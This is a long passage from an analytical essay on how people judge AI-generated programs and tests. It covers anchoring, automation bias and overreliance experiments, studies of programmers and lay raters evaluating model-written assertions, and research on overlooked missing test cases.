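Anchoring is the pull of a first value on later judgments. Suppose a rater who tried out a program on her own would estimate that it handles 70% of orders correctly. If she first sees that 98% of the tests passed, she may start from 98% and come down only to 90%. This is anchoring if her estimate moves further than the tests justify merely because she saw their result first. A colleague's guess or an irrelevant number could have the same effect.

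Automation bias depends on the source being an automated aid, whether or not the aid gives a number. Confirmation bias starts from what the person already believes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes confirmation bias in clinicians who overweight evidence for their presumed diagnosis and ignore evidence against it. Similarly, a rater who expects a program to work may readily accept passing tests and explain away a failure.

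A wrong acceptance can look the same in all three cases. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists saw a suggestion from an apparent AI system before they gave their ratings, so automation bias and anchoring could both have contributed. But anchoring cannot easily explain the omission errors in the flight task, because an aid that gives no message gives no starting value.

The order of information in Skitka's aircraft scenario provides another rough check for anchoring. Students read the computer's message first, and the computer and the gauges indicated problems with different engines. Strong anchoring would have made the students favor the computer, but on average they showed no preference for it.

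In the nuclear scenario, students instead leaned towards whichever source called for a shutdown, with an average of 0.36 when it was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. Skitka attributes this to a preference for acting over doing nothing. Anchoring could also explain it, since that source came first in the text, but Skitka's explanation fits better with the aircraft scenario, where both sources called for action. It also fits her finding that the preference was stronger when doing nothing could endanger people's health. It is unclear which way such a preference would push a rater, because a pass gives the rater a reason both to stop looking for faults and to install the program.

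### Changing the order or the source

Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing when raters see the tests and whom they believe to have written them.

| Change to the rating task | If automation bias is at work | If anchoring is at work | If confirmation bias is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judge the answer before they see the test results | The results can still replace their judgment | The results pull less | The effect depends on whether the results agree with the first judgment |
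| Raters see the same tests but believe a person wrote them | Reliance falls | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Raters first see a number that has nothing to do with the answer | Nothing changes | The number still pulls | Nothing changes |

The order of the evidence should not change an ideal rater's conclusion, because the factors in Bayes' rule give the same product in any order. Suppose the initial odds are 1.5, as in the earlier calculations. A rater's own inspection turns up something suspicious that halves the odds, and a pass from the lax tests multiplies them by about 1.19. If the inspection and the tests provide independent information, the result in either order is 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.19, or about 0.89, a probability of 47%. If raters who saw the pass first were 65% sure on average and raters who inspected first were 50% sure, the order would account for the 15-percentage-point difference.

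Asking raters to judge an answer before they see the test results does not perfectly isolate anchoring, because it also makes them inspect the answer, which they might otherwise have skipped. A cleaner experiment would have both groups do the same inspection and vary only whether they see the test results before or after it.

Changing who is said to have written the tests also needs care, because raters may have good reason to think that people write better or worse tests than models do. Researchers could address this by telling raters how reliable each source is, as Skitka did with the computer and the gauges. Singh and colleagues found no clear effect of labeling code as written by a human or an AI, but they did not label who produced the evidence for it.

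### Relying on the aid to save effort

Relying on automation may often be reasonable. Skitka told Aviation Today in 2000 that people like to take shortcuts. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues developed this idea into a theory in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They propose that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right, and rely on the AI when checking does not seem worthwhile.

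For a rater who has just seen a pass, a simple version of this calculation says that checking is worthwhile if

P(wrong after a pass) × P(check finds the fault) × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose that accepting a wrong program costs $100 and that a check finds half of all faults. In the earlier example, about 17% of the programs that pass the strict tests are wrong, so a check saves $8.70 on average. With the lax tests, 36% of passing programs are wrong and a check saves about $18. If checking takes $10 worth of the rater's time, she should check after the lax tests but not after the strict ones. A rater who cannot read code would find almost no faults by inspecting it, so inspection is never worth her time, however poor the tests are.

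Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with a total of 731 online workers. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The researchers measured how often participants accepted the wrong suggestions.

When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Singh and colleagues similarly found that developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted in the maze, and the path crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, where solving the maze alone took the most effort.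 It made no detectable difference in the small or medium-sized mazes. The researchers had predicted this for the small mazes but had expected the highlighting to help in the medium-sized ones.

Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when the explanation gave the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", than when it highlighted the path. With written directions, they accepted about as many as with no explanation. In an exploratory study, the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall, and participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may not be zero.

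As expected, in a study with 114 participants, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents per correct maze than when they earned one cent. In the last study, with 76 participants, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

By analogy, a pass/fail report is like a suggested exit with no explanation. A readable table of inputs and expected results is more like the highlighted path. For someone without programming skills, the same tests in code are at best like the written directions. The analogy is an inference, and it has an important limit. Every wrong suggestion in the mazes came with a path that crossed a wall, an error anyone could see. A rater may read every generated test and find no such sign, because none of them covers the case in which the program fails.

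### Findings that each explanation leaves open

The effort theory explains much of the flight experiment well. The students had to keep tracking the target and took part for course credit. They would also have scored better by always obeying the aid than the unaided students did by watching the instruments. The theory may also explain the training results. Telling people to verify doesn't make checking easier, but teaching them how aids mislead people may raise their estimate of how often something is wrong.

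The commission errors are harder to explain this way. A glance at the right gauge would have exposed each wrong instruction, yet the students followed about two-thirds of them. The theory could still explain these errors if even a glance felt like too much effort, since Vasconcelos and colleagues allow the weighing to be unconscious. But researchers would need to measure that effort separately, as the last maze study tried to do. If they inferred it from the fact that people didn't check, almost any instance of reliance would fit the theory.

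The pilots' answers also suggest that they were not making a deliberate trade-off, because they shut down engines on evidence they considered insufficient. Aviation Today mentions self-doubt as a possible cause, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has fallen behind, not that the computer is wrong. Self-doubt could affect non-expert raters even more, because they have better reason to doubt their own judgment, but none of these experiments tested this.

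Anchoring fits the mammogram results, but a fixed pull towards the first answer would not explain why a larger bonus reduced reliance in the mazes. Anchoring may overlap with the explanation based on effort if people move away from a first value only as far as seems worth the effort. Automation bias describes the errors in the flight task, but it does not by itself predict that a highlighted path would help in the largest mazes and not in smaller ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues also designed their studies to minimise differences in trust, so their results do not show that trust is unimportant elsewhere.

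A rater who wants to save effort can still make a costly mistake if she misjudges the tests. If she thinks the lax tests are strict, she will expect a $10 check to save her only $8.70 and will skip it, although it would actually save her about $18.

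## Wrong tests that raters accept as right

A rater who can read the tests does not have to guess how strict they are. She can compare each one with the task, as the shop owner could with the $50 test, and discard the wrong ones. This helps only if people recognise a wrong test when they see it. In the most direct experiment on this, programmers caught about half of the wrong tests.

### Three ways a test can be wrong

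The simplest error is a wrong expected value. *CrowdOracles* (Pastore, Mariani and Fraser, 2013) gives the example of a calculator whose addition function always returns 0. A tool that runs it on 5 and 3 records 0 as the expected result, so the broken calculator passes the test.

A written condition can also reject correct outputs, or require too little and accept wrong ones. The table shows each error for the rule that orders of $50 or more ship free unless the parcel weighs over 20 kg.

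| Error | Example | A correct program | A faulty program that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False expected value | A $50 order with a 2 kg parcel pays for delivery | Fails | One that reads "$50 or more" as "more than $50" |
| Condition that rejects correct outputs | Every order of $50 or more ships free | Fails on heavy parcels | One that ignores weight |
| Condition that demands too little | No order under $50 ships free | Passes | One that charges for every order |

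A test condition that is too weak differs from a missing case because the tests cover the situation but still accept a wrong output.

A single condition can both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model-written condition for it requires that if the answer is "yes", the list must contain two unequal numbers that are that close. It checks nothing when the answer is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would pass. It also rejects a correct "yes" for the list [2, 2], because the two numbers are equal.

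Newer models make such mistakes too. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote conditions for 110 programs, and software then tried to prove that each program met them. For one program, different attempts produced a condition that was too weak, one that was too strong and one that was correct. The proof succeeded every time, even with the wrong conditions, which only separate tests exposed.

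### Programmers judging model-written conditions

Kaufman and colleagues showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a plain-English description of the task and a model-written condition for the output. Participants judged whether the condition was accurate and how completely it described the function's behaviour, and they rated their confidence. About two-thirds were professional developers, and most had one to ten years of programming experience.

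The 26 functions came from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For each, the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect condition from an existing collection written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They left out trivial or very long conditions and required the incorrect ones to contain a logic error, not a syntax error. A condition counted as incorrect if it rejected at least one output that the task allows. A condition that demanded too little still counted as correct, and only the completeness ratings could show this weakness.

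| | Correct conditions | Incorrect conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged accurately | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when the judgment was right | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when the judgment was wrong | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the condition was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Participants who accepted an incorrect condition were therefore about as confident as those who rejected one.

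Participants accepted 74% of the correct conditions and only 51% of the incorrect ones, so they were not just guessing. Applying the signal detection formulas to these pooled rates gives a sensitivity of about 0.62 and a criterion of about −0.33, which means that participants found it hard to tell correct conditions from incorrect ones and also leaned towards answering "correct". With the same sensitivity and no lean, they would still have accepted about 38% of the incorrect conditions. Poor discrimination therefore accounts for most of the wrong acceptances, and a warning to be more sceptical would not fix it.

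Such a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a condition is correct. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds by 0.739/0.510, or about 1.45. If half of a model's conditions are correct, one programmer's approval raises the probability that a given condition is correct from 50% to about 59%.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. People may be inclined to accept whatever an AI system proposes, or finding an error in a logical statement may take more effort than confirming a correct one. The response times fit the second explanation, because people who find a counterexample have usually spent longer than those who think of none, soon stop looking and accept the condition. But more careful participants could also have been slower and more accurate, and the experiment could not test the first explanation because it included no human-written conditions.

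An older experiment suggests that the pattern can occur without deference to language models. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues gave 30 students at two South Korean universities printed Java code with conditions from Daikon, a conventional tool that records what always held while a program ran. Depending on the program and the university, students misclassified on average 9.1 to 31.7% of the correct conditions and 26.1 to 58.6% of the incorrect ones. They had only about half a minute per condition, but the programmers in the 2026 experiment took more than three times as long and had the same difficulty.

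Participants did slightly better at judging how much a condition covered. For correct conditions, Kaufman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between the completeness ratings and the share of deliberately broken programs that each condition could detect. They conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness, which is a generous reading of so weak a correlation. Participants also rated correct conditions as more complete than incorrect ones, with average ratings of 2.66 and 2.35.

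### The "common elements" function

The largest difference was for a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The correct condition requires every returned element to appear in both lists, and the result to be sorted and free of repeats. Of the participants who saw this condition, 92% recognised it as correct.

The incorrect condition builds its own list and requires the function's result to match it. It goes through the first list, keeps each item that also appears in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result, and then sorts the kept items. Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4. The correct result is a single 1, but the condition keeps both 1s from the first list, so it compares the result with 1, 1 and rejects it. Only 10% of participants noticed the error.

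The error is hard to see because every part of the task seems to have a counterpart in the condition. For "sorted", the condition sorts; for "common", it looks for items in both lists; and for "unique", it checks that something occurs exactly once. But that last check counts occurrences in the result, while the repeats that cause the problem are in the first list.

The two examples in the task description do not expose the fault either, because the first list in each has no repeats and the incorrect condition gives the right verdict. Swapping the lists in the first example would expose it, because the list that contains the number 5 twice would then come first.

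Checking conditions against a task's own examples removes most of the wrong ones. *DeCon* (2025) did this with model-written conditions for HumanEval problems and filtered out 539 of 671 incorrect ones from GPT-3.5 and 194 of 275 from GPT-4. The rest, about 20% and 29%, agree with every example in the description. If a tool applies this filter first, the rater sees fewer wrong conditions, but the remaining ones are probably harder to catch than average.

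The correct condition also has a weakness. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because an empty list has no elements that are missing from either input, repeated or out of order. The same program would satisfy the incorrect condition too. The 92% were right by the study's definition, but a rater who took the correct condition as proof that a program works could accept this one.

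Results varied widely between functions. The table shows the three functions with the largest differences and the two with the smallest, so these five are not a typical sample. Each percentage is also imprecise because it is based on about 14 judgments per condition on average.

| What the function does | Recognised the correct condition | Caught the incorrect condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the elements two lists share | 92.3% | 10.0% |
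| Reports whether any two numbers are closer than a threshold | 76.9% | 17.6% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Reports whether one of three whole numbers is the sum of the other two | 82.4% | 75.0% |
| Reports whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 18.2% | 82.4% |

For the last function, most participants rejected both conditions. People can evidently reject a condition because it is confusing, just as they accept one because it seems plausible.

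### Explanations of the conditions

The experiment's original purpose was to test whether explanations help. Some conditions had no explanation, and others had a short English comment that was exact, stricter than the condition, less strict, or stricter in some ways and less strict in others. For example, the less strict comment for the correct "common elements" condition described the result as sorted and drawn from both lists but left out that it has no repeats.

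Kaufman and colleagues preregistered the prediction that comments would improve accuracy, depending on their quality. Comments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, and neither did the exact ones on their own, although participants spent longer on the task with a comment (about 105 to 115 seconds) than without one (94 seconds).

Comments that left out part of the condition may have harmed participants' judgment. The odds of a right judgment were 42% lower with them than with exact comments, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.037, with no correction for multiple comparisons). Participants were right 54.3% of the time with incomplete comments and 62.7% of the time with none, a comparison the researchers call anecdotal. Average confidence was 4.25 with incomplete comments and 3.99 with none. The two significant results use different baselines, exact comments for accuracy and no comments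 for confidence. Nobody has shown as strongly that incomplete comments make people both less accurate and more confident than no comments do.

It makes sense that even exact comments did not help. When a comment accurately describes a wrong condition, the reader still has to notice where the condition departs from the task. The comment can save readers from decoding the notation, but these participants could already read Python. In principle, a lay rater could gain more from such a translation.

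### How ten developers reached their judgments

Kaufman and colleagues then asked another ten people, seven of them professional programmers, to think aloud while judging conditions for the five functions in the table. Each person judged three incorrect and two correct conditions, all with exact comments. The researchers identified five strategies, which participants often combined:

- **Clause comparison:** matching each part of the condition with a part of the task or function.
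- **Logic walk-through:** following the data through the condition step by step.
- **Positive examples:** trying an input and output that satisfy the condition.
- **Negative examples:** trying an input and output that make it fail.
- **Intuition:** deciding that it looks right or wrong without a systematic check.

Clause comparison works when the error is an omission. For example, several participants immediately noticed that a condition for the three-numbers function never required the numbers to be whole. Clause comparison works badly when every clause has a counterpart but the clauses are combined incorrectly, as in the "common elements" condition.

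A negative example would have exposed that fault, but participants seldom used negative examples to look for errors. They used them in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged a condition incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected an error and wanted to confirm it. Intuition was the least reliable basis for judgment. It played a part in 12 of the 50 judgments, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

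The ten developers were therefore right 78% of the time. Based on the rates in the table, participants in the main experiment would have scored about 56% on the same mix of functions and conditions. Explaining their reasoning to a researcher may have made the developers more careful. The comparison is rough because the groups were not randomly assigned and the main experiment included poorer comments.

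A reviewer who works more systematically can do well. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one researcher compared 300 formal problem specifications with their descriptions and recorded an error only after constructing a test case that exposed it. The review found 21 of the 22 specifications with confirmed errors. The other was found only during an attempt to prove the program correct. The reviewer was an author of the work and had experience with the notation, so this result is closer to an upper limit than to what a rater would achieve. The count also omits any errors that neither the review nor the proofs revealed.

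### How far the experiment reaches

Kaufman and colleagues did not expect the difference between the correct and incorrect conditions. They noticed it early in the analysis, and their registered predictions concerned only the comments. Exploratory findings often shrink when others repeat the experiment, but this difference is large, and Staats and colleagues had found the same one in both of their student groups 14 years earlier.

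The age of the models affects how often people will encounter a wrong condition more than it affects how people judge conditions. Current models may write fewer wrong conditions, but the remaining errors could be subtler. Participants also did not know that half the conditions in the experiment were wrong. Where nearly all conditions are correct, leaning towards acceptance leads to fewer mistakes.

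The instructions are a more serious limitation. Kaufman and colleagues, like Staats and colleagues, told participants to assume that the code was correct. Participants could therefore use the code as a reliable standard, but a rater who is trying to find out whether the code is right has no such standard, which probably makes her task harder.

Every incorrect condition rejected some correct output, so the most direct harm from approving one is that a correct program fails. The rater may then discard the program, or have the model "repair" it until it gives the wrong output that the condition requires. The experiment did not measure how often people end up accepting a wrong program.

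Experience did not predict accuracy, and neither did Python skill, practice in writing such conditions or use of language models. Staats and colleagues likewise found no correlation with their students' experience, education or grades. These results do not show that lay people would do about as well as programmers, because everyone in the experiment could read Python. Each participant also made only eight or nine judgments, so a single lucky answer changes a person's score by about 12 percentage points, and that much noise could hide a moderate effect of experience. Still, the finding suggests that hiring more experienced programmers would not by itself solve the problem.

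### Judgments by people without specialist training

The closest evidence on lay people comes from Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*. They recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of public volunteers and some from research groups that work with formal logic. Of these, 49 had little or no familiarity with such methods. Each participant judged 30 sets of written conditions for a robot team in a simple game of capture the flag. A set was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win, and invalid if no plan could satisfy it or if it allowed a losing plan.

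Participants chose the correct one of these three answers 45% of the time. Half of the sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognized valid sets but misjudged most of the sets that allowed a loss. Those sets were too permissive, a kind of error that Kaufman and colleagues did not count as incorrect. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped once they found a winning plan, without checking whether a losing plan would also satisfy the conditions.

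The conditions appeared as formulas, decision trees or English. The format made no detectable difference to accuracy, although people tended to prefer the English version. Translating tests into ordinary language may therefore make raters more comfortable without making them more accurate. But this translation was symbol by symbol, and a freer one might work better.

Unlike in the experiments with programmers, familiarity with formal methods predicted accuracy here, though the correlation was modest (0.28). The sample included people with no such background, so the range of skill was wider. The correlation is a further reason to expect lay raters to do worse than programmers at judging conditions. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and equally confident when they were wrong. The conditions did not come from a language model and concerned an unfamiliar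 game, so applying the result to generated tests is an inference.

Raters may find a single expected result easier to judge than a condition. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study of 15 programmers, both model-written tests for one task had wrong expected results. In one, the expected result was that "Hello_world" consists of two lower-case words joined by an underscore. Everyone who had to approve or reject these tests rejected them.

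Another task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that value approved it. When another version of the tool asked people to supply the value themselves, half answered 3. As Fakhoury and colleagues point out, approving 0 may therefore be weak evidence that someone would have rejected 3. Only about five people saw each version of each task.

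A concrete example can also make a subtle point of logic easier to judge. *Intent Formalization* (2026) illustrates this with the task of finding the elements two lists share, the same task on which 90% of programmers missed the faulty condition. The user sees tests with particular lists and, by rejecting one of the tests, establishes that the result should contain no repeats. This is an illustration, not an experiment, and it works only if the tool picks lists where repeats affect the result.

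Pastore and colleagues came nearest to having non-programmers judge expected results directly. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to compare tool-generated tests with a program's documentation and correct the wrong ones. One test, for example, claimed that a newly created, empty stack of items was not empty. The researchers concluded that such workers can perform well, but that this depends strongly on their qualifications and on how clear and complex the tests and documentation are. To qualify, workers had to show some familiarity with such tests by judging three samples. The tests were in Java, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would judge the same facts in plain words.

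The 11 non-programmers who helped Zhong and colleagues select database queries worked with plain inputs and outputs, but they saw no expected results from a model. None of these studies combines lay raters, readable examples and expected results from a language model. The shop owner could probably spot a wrong charge for a $50 order, since she knows the rule and has only one number to check. It would be riskier to assume she could spot the fault in "every order of $50 or more ships free", which sounds like her own rule and is false only for heavy parcels.

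## Missing cases that raters do not notice

Even if the shop owner catches the wrong charge for a $50 order, she may not notice that no test covers a parcel over 20 kg. She can disagree with a wrong test when she reads it, but to notice that this one is missing, she has to think of heavy parcels herself and then look for them in the tests. The report looks the same whether a case was overlooked or left out because it did not matter.

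A missing test is not necessarily a problem, either. The three tests in her report include no $81 order, but she doesn't need one because the $80 order already covers that situation. Any set of tests omits nearly every possible order, so she has to work out which missing cases could reveal a fault that the existing tests could not. This is harder than checking a list somebody else has written.

### Working out the cases from the task

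The delivery rule has two thresholds, $50 for the order's value and 20 kg for the parcel's weight. The value and the weight can each be below, at or above their threshold, which makes nine combinations.

| | Under 20 kg | Exactly 20 kg | Over 20 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | tested | no test | no test |
| Exactly $50 | tested, with a wrong expected result | no test | no test |
| Over $50 | tested | no test | no test |

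The empty cells in this table make the gap obvious, but a list of three tests doesn't show what is missing. The owner would have to draw up the table herself, and she would do so only if she thought to give weight its own columns.

The rule mentions weight, but it does not mention discount codes, which might bring a $55 order down to $45, or an $80 order shipped as two 15 kg parcels. The owner may have firm views on both that she never wrote down. A model that works from the written rule has little reason to test either case, and she will not find the omission by going through the rule clause by clause.

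### Why full code coverage can hide a missing requirement

Programmers often measure how thorough tests are by code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. A computer can calculate coverage without knowing what the program is for, so coverage cannot show that the program lacks something it needs. It is still a tempting figure to show a non-expert, because it is a single percentage and can be calculated automatically.

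The faulty delivery program checks only whether an order is over $50. If it is, delivery is free, and otherwise the customer pays. The $80 order tests the first case and the $30 and $50 orders test the second, so the three tests run all the code and coverage is 100%. The program has no code about weight, so the lack of a weight test doesn't lower coverage.

A correct program would score lower on the same three orders. It first checks whether the order is at least $50 and, if so, whether the parcel is over 20 kg. The two checks have four possible outcomes in total, and the three orders, all for 2 kg parcels, produce only three of them. Branch coverage, the version of the measure that counts these outcomes, is therefore 75% for the correct program and 100% for the faulty one. A rater who chose between the programs by coverage would pick the faulty one, which loses money.

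Low coverage is still informative, because at 75% some of the code never ran and nobody has seen what it does. Even at 100%, when all the code has run, the program may still be incomplete and the tests may check its output incorrectly. The $50 order, for example, counts towards coverage although its expected result is wrong.

Kaufman and colleagues used a stricter technique to check programmers' ratings of completeness. They deliberately broke a correct program and checked whether the tests failed. Developers who start from the faulty delivery program cannot break a weight check that it never had, so this technique also fails to reveal the omission.

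Spreadsheets raise the same difficulty for people who do not think of themselves as programmers. Suppose the owner keeps her orders in a spreadsheet that colours each formula once she has checked it on both cheap and expensive orders. A delivery formula that never refers to the weight column would still end up fully coloured. The display could usefully lower her confidence while uncoloured formulas showed that she had more to check, but it might make her too confident once everything was coloured.

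### Marketing professionals who judged AI data analyses

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied people in much the same position as the shop owner, who cannot program but knows her own business. The 10 participants, from the United States and Britain, worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each judged an AI model's answers to eight tasks about 27 weeks of data from a hypothetical TV company, such as choosing a model to predict sales or explaining sudden peaks.

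The answers described the methods and results in ordinary language, and participants did not see the code. Virk and Liu edited the descriptions where necessary to make them match the code. Every answer had at least one flaw.

Participants had good reason to look for mistakes. A highlighted note with each task warned them that the AI often makes mistakes and that some may be hard to notice. The instructions asked them to identify omitted steps as well as explicit errors. They had to restate a method in their own words before criticising it. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

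Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and every participant missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They flagged explicit errors, such as incorrect logic, more often than omissions. In the first task, the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales, and no participant named one that it should have added. One shortcoming Virk and Liu list for this task is that the AI ignored delayed effects of marketing, such as an advertisement raising sales the following week.

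Lack of technical knowledge does not fully explain these results. Most participants also did not notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored seasonal effects, which matter a great deal in marketing. In another task, the AI looked for the best spending level only within the range of past weeks, and nobody pointed out that the company could spend more than it ever had. Of the 79 flaws that participants did identify, 72.2% involved technical content, so they could criticise technical material when it was in front of them. Not all their criticisms were valid, however, as one participant thought the data for testing a model should outnumber the data for training it.

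With only 10 people, the results are imprecise. If none of them names a missing variable, the true rate among similar people could be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Omissions are also harder to define than errors, because an analyst could always add another variable. A participant might also think of a missing variable without considering it worth mentioning. Every answer was flawed, so the survey could not measure how often such raters would reject a good analysis.

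Virk and Liu suspected that participants overlooked the AI's decisions when these were buried in paragraphs, and accepted them because they could not imagine alternatives. They tested both ideas in a second survey of 18 people. Each person judged four answers written as separate steps and four written as steps with two alternatives listed for each step. Nine people saw each task in each format.

One flaw was much like a missing case. The AI had to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000.

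| Format of the answer | People who noticed that the AI tried only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

People could find this gap by comparing the single price with the range in the task, so they did not have to think of the missing cases unaided. Formatting did not substantially improve detection of any other flaw, and even this improvement may be due to chance. If the format had no effect, a difference at least as large as that between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 would occur about 14% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

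On four tasks, people who saw a list of alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, but on three others, people found more with the steps alone. The alternatives were often too technical for participants to judge, and the additional flaws participants found were not directly related to the alternatives. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have prompted people to think harder in general, but call this early evidence. The second survey also used new AI answers, so format may not be the only reason its results differ from the first survey's.

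These participants judged descriptions of methods, so it is an inference that people would miss gaps in generated tests in the same way. Gaps in tests may be even harder to notice, because a full description of a method mentions each decision the AI made, which a reader can question, while a list of tests includes only the cases somebody thought of.

### Fault trees with missing branches

Psychologists use the term "omission neglect" for people's insensitivity to missing information. An early demonstration used fault trees, diagrams in which engineers sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a tree for a car that fails to start to study how the way a tree is drawn affects people's judgments.

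*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later chapter by the same three researchers, gives the results. One group of 93 students saw a tree with six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch on their tree. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

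Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and a combined 39% to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but on average they attributed only 14%. The last column of the table shows how much of the missing branches' share each group moved to "all other problems".

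| Group and missing branches | "Other" share given | "Other" share due | Missing share moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students: starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students: battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The students assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a reduced tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start.

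The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, but the last column suggests a larger difference. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%, although the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a reduced tree but still did not adjust fully. These results suggest that non-expert raters will probably allow for missing tests even less well than experts do.

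Students in the first group acted as if their named branches covered 86% of failures, when the full-tree estimates put the figure at about 53%. A rater who misjudged her tests to the same degree would believe they catch 86% of wrong programs when they catch only 53%. If 60% of programs are right and 95% of the right ones pass, as in the earlier calculations, she would be about 91% sure that a passing program is right, when she should be about 75% sure.

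Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They also cite Robert Kates's observation that people who manage flood plains seem to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they need to worry about. Similarly, if the shop owner had once lost money on a heavy parcel, she would be more likely to ask whether any test covered weight.

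Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested this explanation against two others. One is that the branches are ambiguous, so people might count an ignition fault under the battery. The other is that people find the tree credible and assume that whoever drew it included everything important.

Whether asking raters to list missing test cases would help depends on which explanation is right. It could help if the cases simply do not come to mind. But a rater who assumes that a competent tester would have covered anything important may see no point in making a list, and her assumption would be reasonable if the model usually chose its cases well. The fault trees at least had a branch for other problems, which reminded people that something might be missing, but a report that three out of three tests passed has no such reminder.

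### Which cases people think of testing

A rater who tries to think of more cases may still choose ones that cannot reveal the fault. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. They proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each set fitted, and announced the rule when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was that the numbers increase.

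Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule, while 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers increase by two. Someone who believed this might try 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24, and would be told each time that the numbers fitted the real rule. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have exposed the mistake, because that set also fits the real rule but doesn't increase by two. Students who were right the first time had tried 8 sets on average, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong. After students learned that their rule was wrong, the next set they chose still fitted it in more than half of cases.

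Wason's experiment became a standard example of confirmation bias, but *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) disputes this reading. It says that people follow a positive test strategy, which means trying cases where they expect the answer to be yes. This strategy can still turn up bad news, because a "no" to 6, 8, 10 would have refuted the students' rule immediately. Positive tests failed to expose the error only because the real rule was broader than the students' guesses, so every set that fitted a guess also fitted the real rule. If the real rule had been narrower than the guess, only positive tests could have exposed the error.

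The same reasoning applies to the delivery program. A positive test is an order that should ship free, and a negative test is one that should not. Suppose 200 of the shop's 1,000 orders should ship free. The program also ships 200 orders free, but it wrongly charges shipping on 10 orders of exactly $50 and wrongly ships 10 heavy parcels free.

| Kind of test | Orders of this kind | Orders the program gets wrong | Chance that one test exposes a fault |
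|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: should ship free | 200 | 10, all of exactly $50 | 5% |
| Negative: should not ship free | 800 | 10, all heavy parcels | 1.25% |

A positive test chosen at random is four times as likely to expose a fault. Klayman and Ha derive the general relation:

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻ × (1 − h)/h

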